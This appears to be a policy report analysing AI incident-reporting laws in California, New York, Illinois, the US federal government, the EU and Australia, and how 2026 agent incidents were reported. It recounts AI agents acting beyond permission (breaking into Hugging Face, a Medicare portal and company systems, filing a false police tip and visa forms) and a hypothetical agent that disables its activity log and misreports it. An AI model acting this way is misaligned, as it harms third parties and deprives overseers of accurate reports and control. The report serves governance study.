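SB 53 applies to frontier developers, companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That is ten times the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. They must report every "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The act's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, covers four kinds of event:

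| Event | Condition for reporting |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them | Death or bodily injury results |
| The developer loses control of the model | Death or bodily injury results |
| A "catastrophic risk" materialises | Harm results |
| The model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | It happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |

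A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or assault without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

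The first three kinds of event are reportable only if they involve actual harm. If thieves copy a model's weights, the developer need not report the theft until somebody gets hurt. By then the thieves are probably running the model on their own computers, where the developer can't see what it does, so the developer may never learn that the theft has become reportable. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the developer must report the theft within five days.

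The fourth kind, which covers events that harm nobody, leaves the most room for doubt. Suppose a developer is testing how well an agent repairs software. An engineer finds that the agent switched off its activity log for 40 minutes, then wrote in its summary that the log had been on throughout. The agent may have been hiding something, or it may have turned the log off to save disk space and then described its usual settings. The engineers see a 40% chance of deception and, if it was deception, a 50% chance that it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The chance that this is a critical safety incident is then 20%, forty times the break-even point in the second section's invented example, but SB 53 has no rule for such a case.

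The definition also excludes some events that alarmed people. California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The act requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This requirement doesn't cover "critical safety incident", so any change to that definition would have to start with the legislature.

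According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI called in August 2026 for an amendment that would require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Developers would find it harder to remain unaware of such conduct. But the passage Engadget quotes is about monitoring, and a company could monitor its models closely and still have no duty to report what it found.

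### When the 15 days start

A developer has 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident" to report it. An analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) describes the limit as 15 days from the incident itself, but the enacted text allows more time.

The act neither defines discovery nor sets a standard of belief. Suppose the engineers in the log example decide on day 20 that the agent did deceive them and that the risk is serious. The developer could argue that it discovered the incident that day, so the report is due on day 35. The state could reply that the developer discovered it on day 0, when the engineer saw the gap in the log, so the report was due on day 15. The NRC used to count discovery in a similar way to the state. The act also requires that it be "liberally construed" to serve its purposes, which helps the state, since one purpose is to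 inform the authorities promptly about emerging risks.

When a developer learns that a critical safety incident could kill or badly injure someone at any moment, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. If a model escapes control and threatens lives but has not yet injured anybody, that counts as a critical safety incident only if it fits the fourth kind. Otherwise, on a literal reading, the 24-hour duty doesn't apply, which is an odd gap in the rule.

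The reporting form must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer that isn't sure whether the event qualifies can't properly explain why it does. The developer may file an amended report if it learns more, but it doesn't have to, and the act has no procedure for retracting a report.

A developer that reports a doubtful event and turns out to be wrong faces little legal risk. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts those that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. It has no similar exemption for a developer that reasonably decided not to report.

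The Office of Emergency Services could settle some of these questions with advice. Its reporting page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a confidential portal for developers and members of the public, but as of August 2026 it gave no guidance for companies unsure whether to report. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) include how to triage incident information among the design choices that California makes at the start of implementation. The office could publish a sentence like the CPSC's "when in doubt, report" without a new law, though as staff advice it would not bind anyone.

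### Confidential reports and a capped fine

Reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law, so companies that disclose incidents risk less bad publicity. From January 2027 the office must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information. Only a few companies train frontier models, so if the office counts one or two incidents in a year, readers may be able to guess whose they were.

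The act gives reports no further protection. The office and the Attorney General may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, after strongly considering trade secrets and security. The act does not bar the use of a report in court. The Attorney General, who alone can sue for penalties under the act, may therefore see a report and use it in such a suit.

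The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The example in the second section used the same fine. In it, a company with a 20% chance of getting caught and a disclosure cost of $50,000 reported only events that were more than 25% likely to qualify. If the court set the fine at $200,000 because the violation was minor, the expected fine would be at most $40,000, which is less than the cost of disclosure, so a company that cared only about money would never report. The fine applies only to large frontier developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the act sets no fine for ignoring it. For a large developer, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, while the AI Act's cap is 3%.

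Employees make it more likely that the state learns of a violation. A developer may not punish staff who work on these risks for telling the Attorney General about one if they have reasonable cause to believe it happened. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, which employees can use on a good-faith belief, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. The act sets no standard of belief for the company itself.

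Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and they can be fined for not following it. A developer could therefore bind itself to report doubtful events by promising to do so in its framework. Few are likely to make that promise, because it would expose them to fines that their competitors don't face.

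### Seventy-two hours in New York and Illinois

Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that the RAISE Act and SB 315 shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours but use essentially California's definition. They add that no escape by an AI agent has so far clearly met that definition.

New York's legislature first passed a broader bill in June 2025. It also covered events that hurt nobody but gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, such as a model acting in ways no user had asked for. The governor signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended version adopted California's approach.

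The effect of a 72-hour limit depends on what starts the clock. Under the June 2025 bill, the clock started when the developer learned of an incident, or learned enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that one had occurred. The governor's office, announcing the amended version, described the limit as 72 hours from "determining" that an incident had occurred. In the log example, suppose that the engineers find a passage in the agent's written reasoning about avoiding observation on day 10 and reach a firm conclusion on day 20. The report would be due on day 13 under a reasonable-belief standard and on day 23 under a determination standard. Day 23 is still earlier than California's day 35, but a determination standard lets the developer decide when its own deadline begins. The wording of the Illinois law matters for the same reason.

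Neither standard would require a report on day 0, when the engineers put the chance at 20%. "Reasonable belief" is a higher threshold than the American device rule's "reasonably suggests", and much higher than NHTSA's, under which an unverified allegation is enough.

| Kind of doubt | California, SB 53 (in force) | New York, RAISE Act (start of 2027) | Illinois, SB 315 (start of 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
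| Did the event happen as it seems? | 15 days from "discovering" the incident | 72 hours; "reasonable belief" in the 2025 bill, "determining" in the governor's summary | 72 hours |
| Did the model cause the harm? | The developer judges; no standard of belief | Essentially California's definition | Essentially California's definition |
| Does the event fit the definition? | No official advice for unsure developers | Essentially California's definition | Essentially California's definition |
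| Was it serious enough? | Any bodily injury after weight theft or loss of control; otherwise the catastrophic-risk tests | Essentially California's thresholds | Essentially California's thresholds |
| Which authority should hear of it? | Office of Emergency Services; police or another agency for imminent danger | New York's authorities | Illinois' authorities |

The last row is more about duplicate reports than doubtful cases. A company with customers in all three states may have to send three reports about one incident, and the first will be due while the company is still investigating.

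### A federal demand without a federal statute

According to a September 2026 Reuters explainer on CNA, no US federal law requires AI developers in general to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models if it has not yet caused concrete harm. However, publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and all 50 states require companies to notify people whose personal data they have exposed. A company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to report it if the behaviour led to no data breach, investor loss or consumer harm.

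The Securities and Exchange Commission's investor rule starts the reporting clock when the company itself decides that an incident qualifies, as New York's law does on the governor's reading. The Commission requires companies to make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident, and New York and Illinois could add the same requirement. The rule will cover more AI developers as they list their shares, and Anthropic filed for a listing in October 2026. But an agent that escapes and does no damage may matter a great deal to a safety regulator and very little to investors.

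In June 2026 Congressman Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced a bill with wider triggers than any of the state laws. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* lists them:

- a model that tries to evade human oversight or resist shutdown
- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft
- capabilities that could enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
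- evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful AI by itself
- other risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats

Developers would have seven days from discovery to report to the Secretary of Commerce, and could supplement an incomplete first report later. None of the listed triggers requires harm, so the theft of weights would be reportable at once, and in the log example the developer would only have to decide whether the agent had tried to evade oversight. The bill would leave the detailed thresholds to the Department of Commerce, which would consult developers, researchers and security officials. The department could therefore also set the standard of belief.

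Anthropic has been lobbying for a different bill, which would require independent evaluators to report. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, which relays a Politico story, registered evaluators would periodically assess each developer and its models. They would have 72 hours to tell the department of a risk that an AI-related weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control would kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The department would then ask a federal judge to stop the model's release. An evaluator has less to lose than the developer by reporting a doubtful case. However, developers could pay evaluators as long as the payments didn't compromise their independence, so an evaluator that reported too readily might struggle to find clients. The reporting threshold is also as high as California's.

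The White House has acted without waiting for Congress. In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted visa applications to a live government website, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. (The administration calls AI "super intelligence".) Days later the task force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a reporting process for breaches, hacks and other incidents (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

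The demand uses the word "must", but no general statute backs it. As late as the end of November, Fischer and Presta found that no federal law clearly required companies to report such escapes. The demand also leaves out what a company in doubt would need to know, and "immediately", taken literally, gives it no time to find out whether an incident has happened. Developers that want the government's goodwill may report a great deal, while others can wait for Michael's process.

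### What the October guidance asks companies to share

The day after the task force's first formal meeting, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the voluntary guidance mentioned in the first section. It defines a control incident broadly. An agent's significant uninstructed actions count if they compromise "explicit or implicit" policies, controls or security measures, whether or not they affect anyone outside the company. In the log example, the agent switched off a means of human oversight without instructions. The event probably qualifies even if the agent did not intend to deceive, so the 20% guess about deception and catastrophic risk no longer matters.

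The agencies count an event as a control near miss only if it presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming a control incident. The near-miss category makes doubt about what counts as an incident matter much less, because an operator that can't decide whether an action was "significant" enough to be an incident can often share it as a near miss through the same channel.

The definition creates a new doubt, because an action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If an agent switched off the log because hidden text in a downloaded file told it to, the agencies would treat the action as instructed, and it would not be the primary cause of a control incident. The operator therefore has to know why the agent acted, and it may not find out until it has examined the logs. Such an attack may still be a cybersecurity incident with its own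 reporting duties.

The last three of the ten practices concern reporting:

| Practice | What operators should do |
|---|---|
| 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, including those that were not its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with their responders |
| 9. Notify government | Meet legal duties first, then voluntarily share control incidents and near misses with units at NIST and the NSA |
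| 10. Share information publicly | Publish details, where appropriate, "as early as feasible" |

According to the National Law Review, voluntary reports should focus on the agent's unsanctioned actions and the reasons for them, not only on which systems it compromised. This helps in doubtful cases because an engineer can describe what an agent did before anyone has decided how to classify it.

The guidance creates no legal duty, but National Law Review expects it to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer behaved reasonably, which could influence contracts, insurance and lawsuits. The publication also advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, noting that the guidance does not address legal privilege, the rule that keeps some communications with lawyers out of court. If companies do this, the government might never see engineers' candid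 accounts.

SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to California's reporting rules if its standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. A developer that chose the alternative and failed to meet it would violate state law. The October guidance covers many more events than SB 53, but the office would have to decide whether a voluntary document can be equivalent to a duty to report within 15 days.

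NIST also plans to study AI-specific reporting needs, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

### Australia's decision to consider a duty

In 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to Australian government systems. An urgent review followed, and in November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays a story in The Guardian. One recommendation was to consider requiring companies to notify the authorities of AI security incidents within fixed time limits. The duty could cover improper behaviour by models and cyber incidents involving autonomous agents.

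The government has therefore agreed only to consider a duty. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that work on the recommendations had begun and that Australia would have a new AI safety regulator. The reported recommendations do not set a deadline or a standard of belief, so Australia can still choose how to treat doubtful cases. If the duty covers "improper behaviour" without defining the term, nearly every report will begin with doubt about what it means.

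Another recommendation could work against the reporting duty. The government will consider a separate criminal offence of failing to prevent harm, which might apply to a company whose model did harmful things because the company had not taken reasonable precautions. A developer that reported a doubtful incident could then be giving prosecutors their first evidence. Australia would need to decide how prosecutors may use these reports before it could expect developers to report frankly.

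### Safe harbours and the objection to them

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports. It also recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. An earlier proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, would protect developers from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme.

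The argument for them is that the most useful reports also carry the most legal risk for the company. As Hoefer points out, a candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as a safety researcher. A company that doubts whether it has to report has another reason to stay silent, because its report might lead to a legal case over an event that nobody else would have noticed.

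The main objection is that safe harbours can shield negligence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safeguard costs $2 million and that without it there is a 10% chance of an incident that costs victims $50 million. A company that has to compensate them expects to pay $5 million without the safeguard, so it buys it. If a prompt report protected the company from those claims, it would save $2 million by leaving the safeguard out and reporting any incident quickly. The regulator would be informed, but the victims would bear the loss from an avoidable incident.

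The objection is strongest against a safe harbour that protects companies from claims for the harm itself. One that covered only fines for late or mistaken reports would leave the $50 million claim in place, so the company would still buy the safeguard. But it would do little to encourage disclosure, since lawsuits may be most of what the company fears.

The protection would work better if it depended on conditions that a company can check in advance, such as reporting within 72 hours and preserving its logs. Lawmakers could instead exclude negligent companies, as aviation's just culture excludes gross negligence. But a company deciding whether to report a doubtful event often doesn't yet know whether it was negligent, and its lawyers would advise it to assume that a court might think so. The protection would then be least certain for the incidents that regulators most need to hear about.

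A safe harbour would probably best begin with near misses. Nobody has been hurt, so it takes no compensation away from a victim, and the company has less to fear from admitting a failure. The company could still become careless if it expected protection whenever an escape did no damage. That risk is smaller if the protection ends when harm occurs, because the company can't know beforehand which escapes will be harmless.

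GovAI also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. These would answer part of the objection, since outside investigators could find negligence that a company had left out of its report. But a company unsure whether an event was reportable might keep quiet to avoid an investigation. A regulator could investigate only events above a published level of severity, so that companies would know that reporting a minor doubtful event wouldn't trigger an investigation.

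*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also proposes a deposit, which does not depend on immunity. Developers would pay it before joining the scheme and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith. If a developer paid $10 million and recovered $2 million a year, hiding an incident in the first year would put the whole $10 million at risk, ten times SB 53's maximum fine for a single violation. The company would remain fully liable to anyone it hurt. The regulator would still have to discover that an incident had gone unreported, and a developer with doubts would want to know whether an honest decision not to report counted as good faith.

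## How the AI agent incidents of 2026 were reported

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acted on other organisations' computer systems without permission. Each company then had to decide whom to tell and when. No AI law clearly required them to tell anyone, so the cases show what companies do when the law leaves them in doubt.

The detection delay lasts from an event until the company notices it, and the reporting delay lasts from then until the company tells the authority. A report-if-in-doubt rule can shorten only the reporting delay, because a company cannot report an event it has not noticed.

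| Incident | Event | Company learned of it | Company told an authority | Public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 21 July, in the EU | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June | August | September | September |
| Three companies (Google) | May | Unclear | Unclear | After nearly two months |
| Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |
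| US visa forms (Anthropic) | One in May 2026, 19 in August of 2025 or 2026 | Late September | 8 October | By 10 October |

### Hugging Face: a disputed duty in Europe and none in California

On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own agents had done it during an internal test (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). According to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026), OpenAI has said that it became aware of the problem only after Hugging Face's disclosure. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI dates the attack to 11–13 July and its discovery that its agents were probably responsible to 20 July. OpenAI therefore took about a week to discover its agents' probable role, and it went public the next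 day.

On 31 July, European Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them of the incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic had announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three companies' systems during security tests.

The dispute over the research exemption gave OpenAI reason to doubt that the AI Act covered the test. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it had never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. It was also unclear whether the attack counted as a serious incident, since nobody was hurt and no critical infrastructure failed.

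Later articles have not cleared this up. Fischer and Presta write that the Act's definition arguably did not cover the attack, but the source they cite, Bastians and Herbosch, concluded that it was reportable.

OpenAI told the Commission anyway, as a report-if-in-doubt rule would have required, so the rule would not have made it report sooner. The rule might not even have applied, because a rule in the AI Act covers only events within the Act's scope. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts are debating whether to update the Act to cover models still in testing. To close this gap with a report-if-in-doubt rule, legislators would have to state that a company must also report when it is unsure whether the Act's exemption applies.

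California took a narrower view. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The attack had injured nobody, so it could qualify only as a case of a model deceiving its developer. Arnold and Llerena examine each condition for such a case. The agents may have deceived OpenAI or simply used every available means to complete their task. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the incident arguably fell outside the exception for tests designed to elicit deception. The hardest condition to meet is a materially increased catastrophic risk, since the attack caused little financial loss.

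With that much uncertainty, a binding report-if-in-doubt rule would have required OpenAI to report to the state by 4 August, unless it could claim to be sure that one of the conditions was not met. The state would have learned little more from the report, because SB 53 requires so few details and OpenAI had already published a summary.

Arnold and Llerena have a more basic objection to SB 53, which expects a company to know before it reports whether an agent was deceptive or whether the risk has risen. Officials often need more information before anyone can judge either. The purpose of reporting, Arnold and Llerena write, is "to produce that information, not to require that it be known". They would accept a provisional report where a full one would get in the way of fixing the problem.

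California's Attorney General has announced an investigation, even though there was no duty to report the attack. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered it. That bill would also have required yearly outside audits, which might have found problems the company had not reported.

OpenAI may have had something to report much earlier. According to Mission Local, the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The outside investigators examined only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had investigated the incident or fixed the problem. It is unclear whether the May activity was an early form of the same behaviour. If it was, a duty to report potentially reportable events might have led OpenAI to file a provisional report about two months before the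 attack, and its reporting delay would be about two months instead of a day.

OpenAI has also sent the Commission a formal report about a less serious event, in which its agents took over a disused German wiki in the spring. According to Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, the Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a serious incident report about the takeover. Hennis finds it hard to fit the event into any of the four harms in the Act. Reporting it was therefore cautious, but may not have been quick. Reuters had reported that OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki for weeks before saying anything publicly, and neither the company nor the Commission has disclosed when the report arrived.

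### The Medicare portal: waiting for the investigation to finish

In June an OpenAI agent breached a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the Australian government in September. Fischer and Presta write that the company waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox.

OpenAI was in doubt about the facts and wanted to complete its internal investigation before telling anyone, so it followed the investigate-first default without a time limit. It has since apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

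This is the case where a binding report-if-in-doubt rule would have made the clearest difference. With a 72-hour limit, the government would have received a provisional report in August, about four weeks earlier. Officials could then have checked their own records and looked for similar intrusions while OpenAI continued its investigation. The rule would not have shortened the roughly two months OpenAI took to notice the breach.

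Australia had no duty to report AI incidents, so a rule for resolving doubt about reporting would have had nothing to apply to. A duty would also have specified which office should receive the report. An email to a public inbox can wait until somebody recognises its importance, so the government may learn of an incident later than the date on the email. American nuclear plants avoid this problem by reporting to a staffed telephone line.

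### Gemini: silence until a newspaper asked

In May, Google's model Gemini broke into three companies' systems during a test that an outside laboratory was running. According to Fischer and Presta, Google told the public after nearly two months, and only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. It is unclear whether that period began with the break-ins or with Google's discovery of them, so we can't tell how much of the delay was in detecting them and how much was in reporting them. Fischer and Presta's account covers only notice to the public, so Google may have told the three companies or a regulator earlier.

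Google has not had to explain its reasoning to a regulator in public, but the most obvious doubt is who should report. The laboratory ran the test and Google built the model, so each could leave the report to the other, as in the triage case. HSF Kramer points out that British and EU data protection law treats an attack by an AI agent like any other, so the three companies may have had their own reporting duties if the break-ins exposed personal data.

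Google's default was not to tell the public. If a binding rule had required each party to report its own part of a doubtful event, as Britain's aviation authority asks, a regulator should have heard from both Google and the laboratory within days. But the public might still have learned of the break-ins from a newspaper, because regulators often keep such reports confidential, as California does. Lawmakers who want the public to know would need to impose a separate duty to publish.

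### Anthropic: 72 days to notice and nine to report

Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator saw it. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and met them the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. Anthropic published a report on 9 October.

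The doubt here was whether such a minor event counted as an incident. Anthropic had told the model not to submit anything destructive, but its instructions did not rule out sending forms. Nobody was hurt. The false statement went to the police rather than to Anthropic, so it hardly fits SB 53's category of a model deceiving its developer. Anthropic told the police about the event even though it thought the model had only been producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone.

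The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and nine more to report it. A binding 72-hour limit would have required it to tell the police by 1 October, cutting the total wait from 81 days to 75. The nine days would have been within California's 15-day limit.

Anthropic also found that a model had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. The department did not process them because they were all incomplete, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. Press reports disagree about the dates. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), citing a department official, puts 19 of them in August 2025 and one in May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20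 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* puts all 20 in May and August 2026. The detection delay for the 19 was therefore either more than a year or at most about two months. Anthropic discovered the forms in late September and contacted officials on 8 October, so the reporting delay is the same on both accounts.

It was also unclear whom to tell about the visa forms, as several offices had an interest. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic notified each agency involved and briefed the White House. A binding rule might have brought these notifications forward by about a week. The White House did not demand immediate disclosure until 9 October, and PJ Media notes that it specified no penalty for failing to disclose.

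Anthropic's public report named none of the outside organisations, and the company said some of them had requested this. The Philadelphia police and the State Department made their own parts public. This shows that a company can tell an authority about an incident promptly without publishing everything at once, and that the authority may prefer this.

### Why detection took so long

Anthropic began reviewing records of its models' tests in July. It looked first at cybersecurity tests in which the models were not supposed to have internet access, and searched for break-ins as serious as those it had disclosed that month. It then extended the review to tests with internet access and to less serious events. Starting with the worst cases was sensible, but it delayed the discovery of the false tip.

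Nobody had required Anthropic to review its records. If it had not done so, it would have had no false tip to report, and the police would have had nothing to complain about, since they found the tip in their own records only after Anthropic told them. A report-if-in-doubt rule could strengthen the incentive not to review records, because every doubtful event that a company discovered would create a duty to report. Arnold and Llerena see the same problem with duties that apply only when a company carries out a risk assessment, and would solve it by setting minimum requirements for the assessment.

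Lawmakers could also set a minimum standard for detecting incidents. Suppose a law had required developers to check the records of every test with internet access within 30 days. Anthropic would have found the false tip by 17 August, six weeks earlier than it did, if its check had been good enough to catch it. The 72-hour reporting limit would have saved only six days. Checking every record costs more than sending a report, although software can do much of the searching.

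Victims can also shorten the detection delay, as Hugging Face did when it noticed and announced the attack. But Hugging Face did not know whose agent was responsible, and OpenAI took another four days to identify the agent as its own. GovAI recommends requiring more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer and specifying what data developers must preserve. Better tracing would have let Hugging Face contact OpenAI directly. It would have helped less in Philadelphia, because a police department that treats a message as spam has no reason to trace its sender.

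### The AI Office's requests for information

The AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It issued its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq. One group of requests covered the safety and security of models, including outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission has not officially named the recipients. Constantin, citing a Euronews report, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after the AI Office judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

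Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the AI Office's questions about the break-ins to October, so the office may have sent more than one round. It asked for more details and whether the incidents had affected any organisations in the EU.

A request for information comes before formal proceedings. According to Mondaq, it is legally binding on providers of general-purpose models and must include its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. A provider that ignores it or answers inaccurately faces the same maximum fine as a company that breaks the Act's reporting rules. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model and require corrective measures. In serious cases, it can restrict the model's availability in the EU.

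Some articles describe these requests as an investigation. Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office "opened an investigation" into the Hugging Face incident, and Constantin writes that the Commission is investigating both companies. The word is fair in its everyday sense, since officials are asking about possible violations. But in December 2026 a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings against both companies that month, or in January 2027 if the decision slipped. The Commission had not announced any at the time of that report.

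Formal proceedings might not settle whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission could find that OpenAI violated its obligation to assess risks, which is separate from the obligation to report, without deciding whether the attack was a serious incident. It would probably still have to explain how the research exemption works, which would help companies that are unsure whether the Act covers their tests.

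Other developers may notice that OpenAI and Anthropic informed the Commission voluntarily and now face formal proceedings. Hugging Face had already made its breach public, so officials might eventually have reached OpenAI without its report. Anthropic's case is more worrying for a company in doubt about reporting, because Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing its own records. Google, which told the public about Gemini only after a newspaper asked, does not appear in Bloomberg's report, although officials may have learned of its case later. Under the Code of Practice, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that does not prevent an investigation. If the Commission fines either company, it could reduce the fine for prompt notice and state the size of the reduction, so that the next company could consider it when deciding whether to report.

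## Near misses in AI: what counts and how they are found

The AI agent incidents of 2026 apparently injured nobody, which is a large part of why the AI laws did not clearly cover them. A duty to report near misses would have covered more of them, but it would need a definition of "near miss" that works for software that often makes mistakes.

### From hazard to harm

According to Wei and Heim, an incident starts with a hazard, a condition in the system that could lead to harm, such as a model's willingness to explain how to make a nerve agent. When the hazard is exposed to the outside world, for example because the company releases the model, the result is what they call a situation, in which an incident can occur. The incident is a near miss if it could have caused harm but did not, and a harm event if it did. The OECD also uses "hazard" to mean a near miss.

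Four invented events show where these stages are easy to apply and where they are not:

| Event | Stage it reached |
|---|---|
| In a closed test, a model helps a researcher plan an attack on a water plant | Hazard, because nobody outside the test could use the answer |
| A chatbot writes instructions for a nerve agent, and a filter blocks them before the user sees them | Situation or near miss, depending on whether a blocked draft counts as an event |
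| An agent tries to copy customer files to an outside server, and a monitor stops it | Near miss |
| A triage model ranks a patient too low, but a nurse has already treated her and never looks at the ranking | Near miss, though probably nobody notices |

A failed safety test remains a hazard, rather than an incident, only if the test is isolated from outside systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face started in an internal test. Wei and Heim write that only outside experts may be able to discover some hazards, so these experts may need a separate reporting channel from users.

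The blocked answer is harder to classify because the filter worked as intended. If every blocked answer counts as a near miss, a popular chatbot might produce thousands a day, but if none does, a regulator might never learn that the model is producing such answers more often. Reporting a monthly count would solve most of this problem. If the filter catches 99% of dangerous answers and blocks 2,000 in a month, about 20 others reached users. A regulator learns more from that estimate than from 2,000 separate reports.

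It also matters when the company catches the answer. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers of automatic checking. Fast filters screen answers as the model produces them, slower software examines the conversations the filters flag, and periodic log reviews look for whatever both missed. If only the log review catches the nerve agent instructions, the user may have had them for a week. The company then can't tell whether the event was a near miss or the start of a harm event, because it doesn't know what the user did next.

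In the triage example, no safeguard worked. The patient was safe only because the nurse happened to see her first, so the event is more worrying than the blocked answer, although it looks less dramatic.

### When almost every error qualifies

The phrase "could have caused harm" does not separate serious events from trivial ones in AI. A chatbot that answered 10 million questions a day and got 1% of them wrong would make 100,000 errors a day, and somebody could have acted on any of them. A wrong boiling point is harmless in a pub quiz but dangerous in a laboratory, and the company usually can't see how the answer was used.

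The EU's guidance on medical devices asks manufacturers to consider what might have happened in less fortunate circumstances. This question works better for products with a stated purpose. The manufacturer of a triage model knows that nurses use the rankings to decide who waits, so it can answer the question. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot can always imagine a user whom a given error would have hurt, so the question doesn't help the developer tell near misses from other errors.

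Some public databases use equally broad definitions and still collect a manageable number of incidents. The AI Incident Database accepts "near harm" events, and the AIAAIC Repository includes events that potentially cause harm. Both rely largely on events that have become public, so journalists do much of the sorting for them. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. The hypothetical chatbot would make that many errors in less than 20 minutes. A company with a legal duty to report has no journalists to sort its errors, so the law has to set a threshold.

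### How many near misses for each accident?

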